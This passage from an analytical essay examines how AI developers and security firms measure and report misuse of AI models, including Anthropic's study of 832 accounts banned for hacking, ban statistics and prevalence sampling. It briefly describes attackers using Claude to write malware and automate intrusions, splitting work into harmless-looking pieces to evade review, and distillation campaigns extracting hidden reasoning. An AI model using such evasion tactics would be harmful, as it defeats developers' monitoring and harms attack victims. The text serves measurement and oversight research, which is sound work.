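| Still secret after one year | 14 | 694 | 98% |
| Still secret after five years | 0 | 161 | 100% |

After a year, espionage makes up about a quarter of the known attacks and almost all of the unknown ones. A scholar who noticed that public espionage cases had taken longer than others to surface could at least infer that the missing cases were mostly espionage.

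Inferring how much is missing is harder because nobody has a list of the attacks that are still secret. This makes the sample truncated in Heckman's sense. In a medical study, by contrast, doctors know which patients are still alive at the end, and survival models can take them into account. In the example, the espionage that surfaces in the first year does so after about six months on average, compared with three months for disruptive attacks. The true average for all espionage is about 33 months. Someone who used only the public cases and didn't allow for truncation would think espionage took twice as long to surface as disruptive attacks, when it took ten times as long.

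Oppenheimer's inference also assumes that attacks missing from the published record are extreme versions of those that took a long time to detect. This is plausible for espionage, but not for a clumsy phishing message to a small charity, which someone may notice within minutes but nobody writes up for publication. His method would therefore tend to miss the gap that Maschmeyer and colleagues found.

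Firms may eagerly publish the impressive state operations they find but find only some of them. That would explain why one study suggests that firms pay too much attention to sophisticated state hackers while the other suggests that state operations are missing. State spying on dissidents can go unreported both because it is secret and because its victims attract little interest from firms. In 2018 the Citizen Lab reported that an operator linked to the Saudi government had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada, with the commercial spyware Pegasus. Abdulaziz was a student with a satirical YouTube channel, and the Citizen Lab detected the attack only because it was already studying the abuse of Pegasus.

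Oppenheimer argues that the missing cases cast doubt on claims that states show restraint in cyberspace. When scholars count few aggressive operations by a country, it may be holding back or hiding its operations well.

### What later researchers have done with the reports

Some researchers still use security firms' reports as a sample of attacks in general. In *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats*, Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,509 reports from 2014 to 2023 on long-term, covert intrusions, mostly by states. They concede that their sources may have selection biases and gaps in coverage, but believe the material as a whole provides "a representative sample".

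Their reasons are that they combined three collections of reports and that 94% of the reports came from highly credible sources. A credible firm is more likely to describe an attack accurately, but it may be just as selective as other firms about which attacks it describes. Combining collections doesn't help much either if the same kinds of firms wrote the reports in all three.

Selection affects some of their findings more than others. They found that attacks had reached 154 countries, which is a safe minimum. They also found that the use of zero-day exploits, which take advantage of flaws unknown to the software's maker, peaked between 2014 and 2016 and then declined. This trend could come from a change in attackers' methods or in what firms considered worth publishing.

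Reporting delays affect the most recent years in Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues' sample. The number of reports fell from 207 in 2020 to 74 in 2023, and they warn that recent incidents are probably still undocumented. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, used a statistical model to correct for similar delays in databases of cyber losses, and still found that malicious incidents had grown exponentially over two decades. Such a correction cannot account for incidents that are never reported.

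Even the material that firms sell gives a partial view. Bouwman and colleagues compared the indicators that two leading vendors supplied on 22 hacking groups. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) describes the overlap as marginal or nonexistent, and *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) gives it as 2.5 to 4.0%. Reading a second vendor's reports would add a lot of new material, but not necessarily different kinds of victims if both vendors sell to the same kinds of customers.

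Journalists then choose from cases that security firms have already chosen, which Makridis, Maschmeyer and Smeets call a "double bias" in *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media*. They found that operations with zero-day exploits received significantly more news coverage, but that attribution to Russia, China, Iran or North Korea made no significant difference. If public discussion focuses disproportionately on those countries, the skew may therefore not come from journalists. The security firm's nationality may matter more. Makridis and colleagues note that the Russian firm Kaspersky has reported on covert Western operations that few others covered.

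### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

Anthropic's choice of "notable and novel" cases closely matches the preference for unusual techniques that Maschmeyer and colleagues describe. Their finding that commercial reports neglect poor victims applies less well to AI developers. An AI developer monitors the people who use its model, whoever their targets are, so Anthropic can notice someone using Claude against a charity that isn't its customer. Surveillance was the largest category in Anthropic's September 2026 report, and OpenAI has described Chinese operations against dissidents, so AI developers' reports do not show the same neglect of civil society as the commercial reports.

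Security firms and AI developers also have different incentives to publish. A security firm reports an attack on someone else's system and sells protection against such attacks. An AI developer has a reason to stay silent that a security firm seldom has, because its report reveals that its own product helped the attacker. Critics of Anthropic's November 2025 report still saw it as a sales pitch, because describing a model as dangerous also implies that it is capable.

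Social media companies are a closer match to AI companies, since they too search their own records and report abuse of their own products. *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and douek, 2021) examines what Facebook, Twitter and Google disclosed about covert influence operations after Russia's interference in the 2016 American election. Each company defined the category differently. Twitter's archive included only campaigns it could reliably attribute to a government or a state-linked actor. Facebook disclosed several campaigns by Americans targeting other Americans, but Twitter and Google disclosed none of these, even when reporting had confirmed that they spread across several platforms. Google and Twitter disclosed activity by Spamouflage, a large operation based in China, but Facebook's reports on influence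 operations omitted it.

A platform can also remove an influence operation as spam, in which case it counts the accounts in a large spam total and publishes no case study. François and douek argue that this flexibility lets companies under-report operations to avoid scrutiny or over-report them to look diligent. Outsiders who don't know how many campaigns existed cannot tell a rise in misuse from a change in labeling. AI developers have similar latitude. Anthropic banned the users in two of its biology cases for breaking its regional rules. If it had not chosen to publish those cases, a count of regional bans would not have shown that any involved toxins.

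Outside tips also bias which operations get reported, because a government or company that supplies them has little reason to report its friends. The French government sent Facebook evidence of a Russian influence campaign in Africa while people associated with the French military were running their own campaign there. Facebook exposed the French network as well. OpenAI and Anthropic also act on outside tips.

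Commercial interests can also discourage a company from naming an attacker. Insurance Journal (2026) carried a Reuters story in February about a report by Palo Alto Networks, a security firm, on hackers who had broken into government and infrastructure organisations in 37 countries. Two unnamed sources said that a draft had linked the hackers to Beijing, but that executives softened it because they feared retaliation against staff in China or clients elsewhere. The published version referred only to a state-aligned group in Asia. China had recently banned the firm's software, but the company denied that China's procurement rules had influenced the wording.

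If the sources are right, a firm with business in China had a reason to leave China out, which would work against the slant that Maschmeyer and colleagues found. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so it has fewer sales to lose there. It might be more cautious about a country where it hopes to sell, though it did publish a case linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates.

In the Palo Alto story, a researcher at a rival firm, SentinelOne, had seen similar activity and publicly linked it to China. AI developers mostly lack this kind of outside check. Several security firms can encounter the same intruder on different networks, but only the developer holds the conversations in which someone misused its model. A rival can help if the same person also used the rival's model, or if the operation left traces elsewhere.

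Oppenheimer's approach could work for AI misuse if developers published three dates for each case: when the misuse began, when they detected it and when they first made it public. Outsiders could then see which kinds of operation take longest to find. However, a developer can find old misuse only in conversations it has kept, whereas an intruder's software can stay on a victim's computer for years until someone discovers it. If a developer has deleted its records, misuse that it missed at the time may never surface, and outsiders could not tell how much there was from the cases it reports as slow to detect.

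## Anthropic's analysis of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's September 2026 report contains six hacking cases, but the company bans many more accounts for hacking than it writes up. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 of those accounts together. It treats every account the same way, so readers can see what ordinary hackers ask Claude for as well as what the most striking ones do. The share of accounts it rates medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study year to 56.1% in the second.

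### From a ban to a score

Guru and colleagues started with accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and kept only those with enough detail about the malicious activity to classify it. They summarised what each account had done, extracted the hacking methods, and matched these to ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the non-profit MITRE. The catalogue has 14 tactics, which are an attacker's aims at different stages, such as getting into a network or stealing data. It lists techniques for achieving each aim. The 832 accounts produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics.

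Anthropic then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts.

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of intent, technical skill, threat intelligence about the actor, and efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model can enable the harm requested, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences, based on classifier scores and investigators' judgement |

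Claude itself grades technical skill based on the account's prompts and tools. Coding tools such as Claude Code and direct programming access (the API) score highest under "vulnerability" because they can automate actions.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack fails if any of them is missing. Anthropic adds them so that a zero in one part does not hide high values in the others. Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally makes an exploit that could spread by itself while experimenting with a coding tool. Multiplication would give a risk of zero because the user has no harmful intent, even though the model helped make something dangerous. Their other example is someone who openly sets out to write malware and succeeds, but has no known victim yet.

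Adding the points together suits a system for deciding where to investigate, but it makes the totals harder to interpret. An account with 30, 15 and 0 points gets the same total as one with 10, 15 and 20, although only the second shows any sign of impact. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It also does not measure sophistication or uplift, because it combines skill and the model's contribution with intent, evasion and choice of product.

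### What the accounts used Claude for

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. Of the 832, 574 (69%) used it to develop capabilities, mainly by writing malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one compromised machine to others in the same network, known as lateral movement. The lateral movement figure leaves out anyone who wrote a tool with Claude and then ran it by hand or with another company's model.

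The requirement for detail probably affects other figures. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code. Claude Code logs are likely to contain more detail about an attack than a chat would, so these accounts may have been more likely to stay in the sample. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques, but that figure may be too high, because someone who asked for one phishing email and left may not have given Anthropic enough to classify.

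The GTG-1002 espionage campaign scored the maximum of 100 on the study's risk scale, compared with an average of 46.8. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many techniques as its 30, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attributed its high score to the software framework its operators had built around Claude Code. Anthropic had therefore devoted an entire report to the riskiest hacking operation it had seen, by its own measure. That report alone gives a poor idea of the typical banned account, whose user was more likely to be writing malware than running an automated break-in.

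### Rival explanations for the rise

The rise in risk ratings is unlikely to be due to chance. If each half-year had about 416 accounts, random variation could plausibly produce a difference of about seven percentage points, but the actual difference was 22.6 points.

The rise was mostly a move from low to medium risk. Anthropic supplied data on 793 accounts for the *2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, which puts fewer than 1% of them in the high or critical categories. A moderate change in scores can also produce a large jump in the share above a cut-off. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average increase of about 0.6 standard deviations would be enough to produce the whole rise.

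Better detection could have produced the difference between the two half-years by changing which accounts entered the sample. In this invented example, the same people misuse Claude in both periods.

| | Low risk | Medium or higher | Share medium or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misusing accounts, each half-year | 3,000 | 1,000 | 25% |
| In the sample, first half-year | 240 | 120 | 33% |
| In the sample, second half-year | 240 | 305 | 56% |

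For this to happen, the riskier accounts would have to become about 2.5 times as likely to enter the sample, while the chance for low-risk accounts stayed the same. That is a large change for one improvement in detection, but two smaller changes could combine to produce it. If riskier accounts became 1.6 times as likely to be caught, and those caught became 1.6 times as likely to have enough detail, perhaps because investigators spent more time on them, the combined effect would be large enough (1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 2.6). A general improvement that caught twice as many accounts of both kinds would leave the share unchanged.

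Detection can also raise the scores of accounts that Anthropic would have caught anyway, because classifier scores count towards impact. Verizon lists the number of detection hits among the signals that Anthropic uses to rate risk. If Anthropic added classifiers during the year, the same requests could have set off more of them in the second half and received a higher rating. Guru and colleagues say improved detection may have contributed to the rise, but do not estimate how much.

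New products may also have caused the rise. The vulnerability part of the score depends on what the model can do, so the same request could score higher when made to a more capable model. That would be a real increase in danger, but would not mean attackers had changed. A move from chat to Claude Code should also add points. If that move had caused most of the rise, Claude Code users should have scored noticeably higher than others, but accounts that used only chat, only the API or only coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles over the year.

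The mix of people using Claude may have changed too. If capable hackers switched to Claude from a rival's model, Anthropic's scores would rise without any change in hacking overall.

Anthropic's best evidence that behaviour changed is its data on techniques, which it recorded separately from the overall score. Between the two halves, account discovery (finding valid user accounts inside a compromised network) rose 8.9% and automated data theft rose 6.2%, while capability development fell 12% and phishing fell 8.6%. People were apparently using Claude more for work inside networks and less for preparation, but the same pattern could appear if classifiers had become better at detecting work inside networks.

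These shifts look modest beside the jump in ratings. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, and Guru and colleagues say the general pattern, with little activity in the later stages of an attack, remained stable. They also say the growth in riskier accounts was concentrated among people using Claude for activities such as lateral movement, stealing stored passwords and installing web shells, which give an attacker remote control of a server. Lateral movement can explain only part of that growth. If the halves were equal in size, and all 54 accounts involving lateral movement were in the second half and would otherwise have been rated low, they would account for 13 of the 22.6 points.

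Some of the rise probably reflects a real change in behaviour, since the techniques moved in the same direction as the scores, but the published figures do not show how much. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary released on the same day, describes the findings as "evidence consistent with" AI making attackers more threatening. The longer study claims that the rise "suggests" AI is helping attackers carry out increasingly sophisticated operations. The summary's wording is more accurate, because the same evidence is also consistent with better detection.

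### Whether the number of attackers is growing

Guru and colleagues' first key finding is that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing. Their main evidence is that the share of accounts rated medium or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1%, but this change in the make-up of the sample cannot show that the number of actors grew. If 600 of the 832 accounts had come from the first half, for example, the number rated medium or higher would have fallen from about 201 to about 130, even as their share rose as reported.

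The size of the dataset doesn't support the claim either. Anthropic gave Verizon 11 months of data on 793 accounts, then extended the period to 12 months for its own study, bringing the total to 832. The extra month therefore added 39 accounts, compared with an average of 72 in each of the first 11. The lower figure doesn't show that hacking declined, because Anthropic may not have finished investigating recent cases and may have changed which earlier accounts it included.

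Even a rising count of banned accounts could come from better detection or a larger user base. The study also treats each account as an actor, though one hacker could open several, especially after a ban. The study does not establish that the number of people using AI to hack is growing, though it may well be.

### Skill and risk within the sample

Selection also affects comparisons among the 832 accounts. Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from each actor's total risk score, to avoid comparing skill with itself, and found that skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28). Differences in skill would then account for about 8% of the variation in the remaining score (0.28²).

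Collider bias can make skilled operators look careless. It could also make the link between skill and risk look much weaker than it is among all the people who misuse Claude. Suppose the true correlation is 0.66 and both measures follow bell curves. If Anthropic caught only the half of accounts with the highest combined skill and risk scores, the correlation among those accounts would be 0.28.

Selection is messier in practice, and it could distort the link in another way if skilled people are better at hiding. Claude may also mistake an expert who delegates everything for a beginner, and random grading errors would tend to weaken the correlation too.

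Guru and colleagues also removed skill from the score, and the ranking of accounts hardly changed, with the top six in the same order. Their ranking therefore does not depend much on how Claude graded skill. This is expected, because skill is only one of several factors in a part of the score worth 35 points.

Anthropic also argues that skill is a weak predictor of how much uplift an actor gets from AI, but its score does not measure uplift. It reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, and treats this as a sign that AI has narrowed the gap. But the sample has no figures from before AI, or from hackers who don't use it, so it can't show how wide the gap used to be. The requirement for detail may also have narrowed the gap in the sample by excluding unskilled people who tried one or two things and gave up.

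The highest-risk accounts used Claude more for work inside networks. The 54 accounts that used it for lateral movement scored an average of 10.5 points higher than the others. Part of that link is built into the score, since someone moving through a real network is likely to receive more points for impact.

### How Verizon used the data

Verizon asked whether attackers were using AI for methods that defenders rarely see. For each technique in the Anthropic data, it counted how many malware programs or hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue used it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers automate and scale up familiar methods, which fits OpenAI's statement in October 2025 that it had found no new tactics in its hacking cases.

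Verizon notes that the test could not have found an entirely new technique, because Anthropic had sorted every observation into existing categories. Guru and colleagues add that the catalogue has no entry for an AI system that chains together the stages of an attack by itself, which they consider the most important behaviour in GTG-1002. Detection could also bias the result towards known techniques if classifiers recognise familiar methods more easily.

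Verizon also compared the Anthropic data with its own breach data, which comes from many organisations. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, more than any other method. But the use of phishing to get in had barely changed in Verizon's breaches, and the company suggested that AI was not making it more successful against those victims. The comparison is a useful check because Anthropic's classifiers did not select Verizon's breaches. It cannot test the rise in risk scores, since the breach data ends in autumn 2025 and misses most of the second half-year.

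The separate executive summary of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* says that "the median threat actor" sought AI help with 15 techniques. The figure covers only accounts that one company had banned and could describe in detail, so it excludes anyone who hacked without Claude. The full report explains where the data came from, and its appendix does not claim to represent all breaches. But someone who reads only the summary's passage on generative AI could easily think the figure applies to hackers in general.

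### Figures that would settle the trend

Verizon recommends that the industry track how many actors develop a higher-risk profile. That number won't mean much unless Anthropic publishes more about how it produces it. It could start with the average of each part of the score in each half-year. If most of the rise came from the impact part, for instance, changes in classifiers would be a more likely explanation than if it came from skill. Anthropic could also recalculate the rise among accounts that used the same model through the same interface, which would remove most of the effect of new products.

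The claim that actors are growing in number would be easier to test with monthly counts of all accounts banned for cyber misuse, including those the study dropped for lack of detail. The counts should be broken down by whether automated safeguards or investigators first flagged each account. Anthropic would also need to link accounts that probably belong to the same person.

To test the effect of better detection, Anthropic could run its March 2025 safeguards on the accounts it banned in the second half-year, then calculate the medium-or-higher share among those the old safeguards would have caught. Graders who don't know the dates should score a mix of accounts from both halves by the same rules. Better classifiers would be a good explanation for the rise if the share fell back towards 33%, but a poor one if it stayed near 56%.

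Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has used these findings to update its classifiers to catch the highest-risk actors, so a repeat of the study would need such a test even more.

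## Measuring how common misuse is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that more evidence has emerged of attackers using AI in real cyberattacks. Some of that evidence comes from AI companies' own analyses. It shows that such misuse happens, but there is still little systematic data on how often criminals misuse AI and how much harm they do with it.

Developers publish totals of the accounts they ban and the networks they disrupt, but without a denominator these counts don't show how common misuse is. Social media companies measure misuse better by checking a random sample of everything on the platform.

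### Totals of banned accounts and disrupted networks

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), last updated in July, gives the number of accounts the company banned in the first half of the year. The January 2026 edition, also titled *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), covers the second half of 2025. The other reports in the series are *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *Platform Security* (2025).

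| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

Bans rose nearly eightfold in the last six months of the series, though more users or better detection could explain some of the rise. The July page does not give the total number of accounts, so readers can't work out what share Anthropic banned.

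Many of the bans may also have little to do with crime. Both 2026 editions list breaking the terms of service and using Claude in a country where it isn't available as grounds for a ban, whereas the 2025 editions mention only the Usage Policy. Wider grounds could help explain why bans doubled in late 2025, but not the later jump, unless Anthropic began to enforce the same rules more strictly. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's hacking study equal less than 0.1% of the bans in the second half of 2025 alone.

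One operator can also account for thousands of bans. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* cites Anthropic's finding that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If such an operator replaces every account it loses, faster banning raises the number of bans. Stricter sign-up checks would lower it, because the operator would open fewer accounts.

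Some bans are mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans after appeals. That was 11% of the appeals it received, up from 3% in the previous half-year. If 11% of all bans had been wrong, there would have been about 1.2 million mistakes. The real number is probably lower, since people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal.

The July page also shows how a total depends on the detection tools used. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house. About 84% came from software that compares uploads with known abuse images, and 13% from a classifier that looks for new ones. Users may mostly upload known images, or known images may be easier to recognise. The figure in the January edition was 5,005 "pieces of content", not reports, so we can't safely conclude that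 the problem tripled.

OpenAI counts networks, and its October 2025 total of over 40 covered those it had "disrupted and reported", so it would have left out any network that OpenAI banned without publishing a case. A year later, CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations* reported that OpenAI had studied 30 influence operations since early 2024. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were behind the two newest, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, so OpenAI's count of operations can't be compared with Anthropic's count of accounts.

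All these totals are biased because a company that invests more in detection finds more violations, even if its users behave no worse. Dividing by usage doesn't remove this bias. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, plots a ratio of incidents to usage and discusses biases in both figures. This ratio accounts for a growing user base, but if usage stays level and a company doubles the share of incidents it finds, the ratio also doubles. An insurer that based its prices on this ratio would charge companies more for being better at detecting incidents.

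*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also relies on incident records. It rates the harm from criminal misuse as substantial and adds that incident numbers "continue to rise rapidly". Those numbers would also rise if people used AI more, or if more people reported incidents.

### How social media companies estimate a rate

Facebook faced much the same problem with hate speech. By 2021, it was finding over 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. But that percentage leaves out any hate speech that neither Facebook nor its users caught. Facebook (2021) conceded that the figure "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and called prevalence its most important metric.

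Meta, Facebook's parent company, defines prevalence as the share of all content views that went to rule-breaking content. Staff draw a sample of views and label each one as violating or not. Two people may review the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. If they estimate the prevalence of nudity at 0.18% to 0.20%, then about 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views were of content that broke the nudity rule. The range is a 95% confidence interval, which reflects the uncertainty from checking only a sample.

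Some violations are so rare that a sample contains too few to estimate their frequency reliably. Meta then reports only an upper limit, such as "no more than 4 in 10,000 views" for terrorist propaganda.

Reviewers can find more violations for the same effort by checking risky content more often, but they then have to correct for this when they estimate how common violations are. Suppose a classifier sorts a million posts into 10,000 risky ones and 990,000 that look safe, and reviewers check 1,000 of each. They find 200 violations in the risky group and one in the safe group. Each risky post they checked stands for 10 posts and each safe one for 990, so the estimate is 2,000 + 990 = 2,990 violations, or 0.3%. Because the classifier only decides which posts reviewers check, a poor one makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The estimate depends heavily on the one violation in the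 safe group, since a second would have raised it to 0.4%.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. The system is more likely to pick items with more views and higher risk scores. A language model then labels the sample, which costs less than a tenth as much as human review and takes about a fifteenth of the time, at comparable quality. Pinterest has run the system daily for over a year. The estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a company that relied on reports would have missed much of what the sample found. Pinterest keeps the rates for sensitive policies confidential.

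Sampled rates can also change for reasons other than behaviour. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the prevalence of nudity on Instagram at 0.09% to 0.11%, up from 0.06% to 0.07%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta could test this by having the newly trained reviewers relabel some of the old samples.

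### The rates that AI developers have published

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives estimates of how common three mental health concerns are, with one figure per user and one per message for each.

| Possible signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
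| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some users appear in more than one row.

OpenAI calls the figures an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. It does not say how many conversations it examined, how it chose them or how large the error might be, so the figures are less informative than Meta's ranges. But they do cover a stated population and period, unlike any total of banned accounts.

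Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published an equivalent rate for malicious use. The closest thing is the claim, in the headline of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, that ChatGPT flags more scams than it fuels. That could be true whether scammers account for one conversation in a hundred or one in a million. The comparison also probably makes ChatGPT look better than it should, because scammers, unlike people who ask whether a message is a scam, have a reason to hide what they're doing.

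Misuse is probably harder to measure by sampling conversations than distress is. Reviewers can often recognise suicidal thoughts in a single conversation, but a request to translate a lawyer's letter looks the same whether the lawyer is real or invented for a scam.

### When most flags are wrong

Language models or simpler classifiers would have to label most of any large sample, and they make mistakes. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

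Suppose that 0.01% of conversations, also one in 10,000, are misuse. A classifier catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million conversations, the results would be:

| | Misuse | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 998,900 | 998,920 |
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 0.108% of conversations, and only 7.4% of its flags are correct. A developer that published the flagged share as the rate of misuse would overstate the true rate by a factor of almost 11.

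If the developer knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct for them. Dobi and colleagues use a standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (share of misuse caught − false-positive rate)

Here that is (0.108% − 0.1%) ÷ (80% − 0.1%), which gives the true 0.01%.

The top line of the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in either one can change the estimate a lot. If the false-positive rate were really 0.09%, the same flags would imply that 0.023% of conversations were misuse, more than twice as many. If it were 0.11%, the formula would give a rate below zero. A mistake about how much misuse the classifier catches matters far less. If it caught 70% instead of 80%, the estimate would rise only to 0.0114%. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their labelling model mainly to avoid false positives. They also treat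 sudden rises in a rare violation as suspect until someone has checked them, because labelling errors tend to push such estimates up.

Measuring the false-positive rate accurately enough takes a lot of work. If staff ran the classifier on 10,000 conversations they had already confirmed as innocent, it would wrongly flag about ten. With only ten errors, the false-positive rate could be anywhere between about 0.05% and 0.18%, and the corrected rate of misuse anywhere from zero to about 0.07%. To estimate the misuse rate to within a fifth of its true value, staff would need about 15 million confirmed innocent conversations.

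Having people read the flagged conversations takes less work. Reviewing all 1,080 would identify the 80 real cases, so the false-positive rate would no longer matter. The classifier would still have missed 20 cases among nearly a million unflagged conversations. A random check of 10,000 of these would have about an 82% chance of finding none of the missed cases. That result would still be compatible with misuse in up to about 0.03% of the unflagged conversations, so the developer could place the overall rate between 0.008% and about 0.038%. That range is wide, but it is more informative about prevalence than a count of 11.4 million bans.

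Testing the classifier on past misuse is not a reliable substitute for this check, because the developer only knows about cases that earlier classifiers and investigators detected. The classifier could catch 80% of those cases but only 8% of all misuse. The 80 correct flags would then come from 1,000 cases of misuse, rather than the 100 that an 80% catch rate would suggest.

### What a sample leaves out

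Random sampling finds only misuse that reviewers can recognise. A sample of conversations will miss an operation that divides its work into harmless-looking pieces, as the hackers behind GTG-1002 did. Reviewers would do better to sample accounts and read a month of each one's conversations together. This would help with an operator who uses one account for everything, but not with one who spreads the work across thousands.

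OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes operators who spent July trying to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models. On July 24 and 25 they made 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. That is about four requests per user, which might not have seemed unusual to someone reviewing a single account. OpenAI identified the wider cluster of over 15,000 users because their prompts followed a related pattern. Random samples are a poor way to find such patterns because they seldom include many accounts from the same network.

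Companies may never be able to sample some use. Meta's estimates cover the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but leave out private messages, where scammers might well do most of their work. AI companies have similar gaps if they agree not to store or review some customers' conversations, or if other companies host their models. Anthropic says it scans for child abuse images on its own services, and Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI still has to give models hosted by partners the same protections against distillation as its own products.

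Traffic that a developer can't review could have a large effect on an estimate of misuse. Suppose a developer can review 80% of its traffic and finds a misuse rate of 0.01% there. If the other 20% contained no misuse, the overall rate would be 0.008%. If people who wanted to avoid scrutiny had moved to that 20% and raised its misuse rate to 0.1%, the overall rate would be 0.028%.

One developer's rate also leaves out how people use other companies' models, or the 11,598 uncensored models that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examined. A company's rate may fall because people who misused its models have switched to others.

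### Accounts, conversations or operations

OpenAI's estimate of the percentage of users who show signs of psychosis or mania is seven times its estimate of the percentage of messages that do. The two percentages can both be right because a user counts after one such message, however many ordinary ones they send. The percentage of users also depends on the period measured. If 0.07% of users show these signs each week, the figure for a year could be anywhere from 0.07%, if they are the same people every week, to about 3.6%, if they are different people every week and the total number of users stays the same.

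False positives add up in a similar way. The classifier in the earlier example wrongly flags one innocent conversation in a thousand. If its errors were independent, an innocent user with 100 conversations a month would have a 9.5% chance of being flagged at least once that month. A developer that counted every flagged user as a misuser would greatly overstate the number of bad accounts.

Which kind of misuse looks most common also depends on the unit counted. Suppose a developer has a million accounts with 100 million conversations in a month, and somehow knows about all the misuse among them.

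| | Operations | Accounts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 1 | 5,000 | 250,000 |
| Scams | 200 | 400 | 40,000 |
| Hacking | 20 | 20 | 10,000 |
| All misuse | 221 | 5,420 | 300,000 |
| Share of all use | – | 0.54% | 0.3% |

Scams make up 90% of the operations but only 7% of the accounts. Another 92% of the accounts are used for distillation, and they all belong to one network. If the developer shut that network down for good, the share of accounts involved in misuse would fall from 0.54% to 0.04%, but the number of operations would fall only from 221 to 220.

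There is no figure for the percentage of operations that are malicious because nobody counts the legitimate ones, such as real law firms or ordinary software projects. Operations are also hard to count. OpenAI, for example, describes its distillation case as one campaign and attributes a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot, but says it is unclear whether all the operators belonged to a single actor.

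Developers also have to decide whether to count requests that the model refused. Meta uses prevalence to measure what it failed to prevent, so it doesn't count content it removes before anyone sees it. An AI developer that followed this rule would exclude refusals, and its rate would show how well its safeguards worked. Counting refusals would show how many people tried to misuse the model, and that number could rise while the rate without refusals fell.

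Meta's measure assumes that harm is proportional to views. Conversations with an AI model vary much more than views do in how much harm they can cause. The orthopoxvirus grant application that Claude drafted would barely change any of these rates, while a single romance scam could add thousands of conversations.

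## Evidence gathered outside the AI developers

Most of the figures on misuse so far come from the records of the companies whose models people misused. Outsiders can't read those records, but they can find the files that attackers leave on computers, watch the networks that attackers break into, and read what criminals offer to sell one another. All of these sources have large gaps, but the gaps are different from those in a developer's logs, and the sources sometimes reveal an operation that no developer has described.

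### Files that attackers left behind

Coding assistants such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex leave logs of the user's prompts on the machine where they run. In 2026 Talos, the threat research arm of the network equipment company Cisco, published an analysis of prompt logs, instruction files, programs and stolen data that attackers had left behind. Talos calls the collection "a significant corpus" but does not give its size or explain how it obtained the files.

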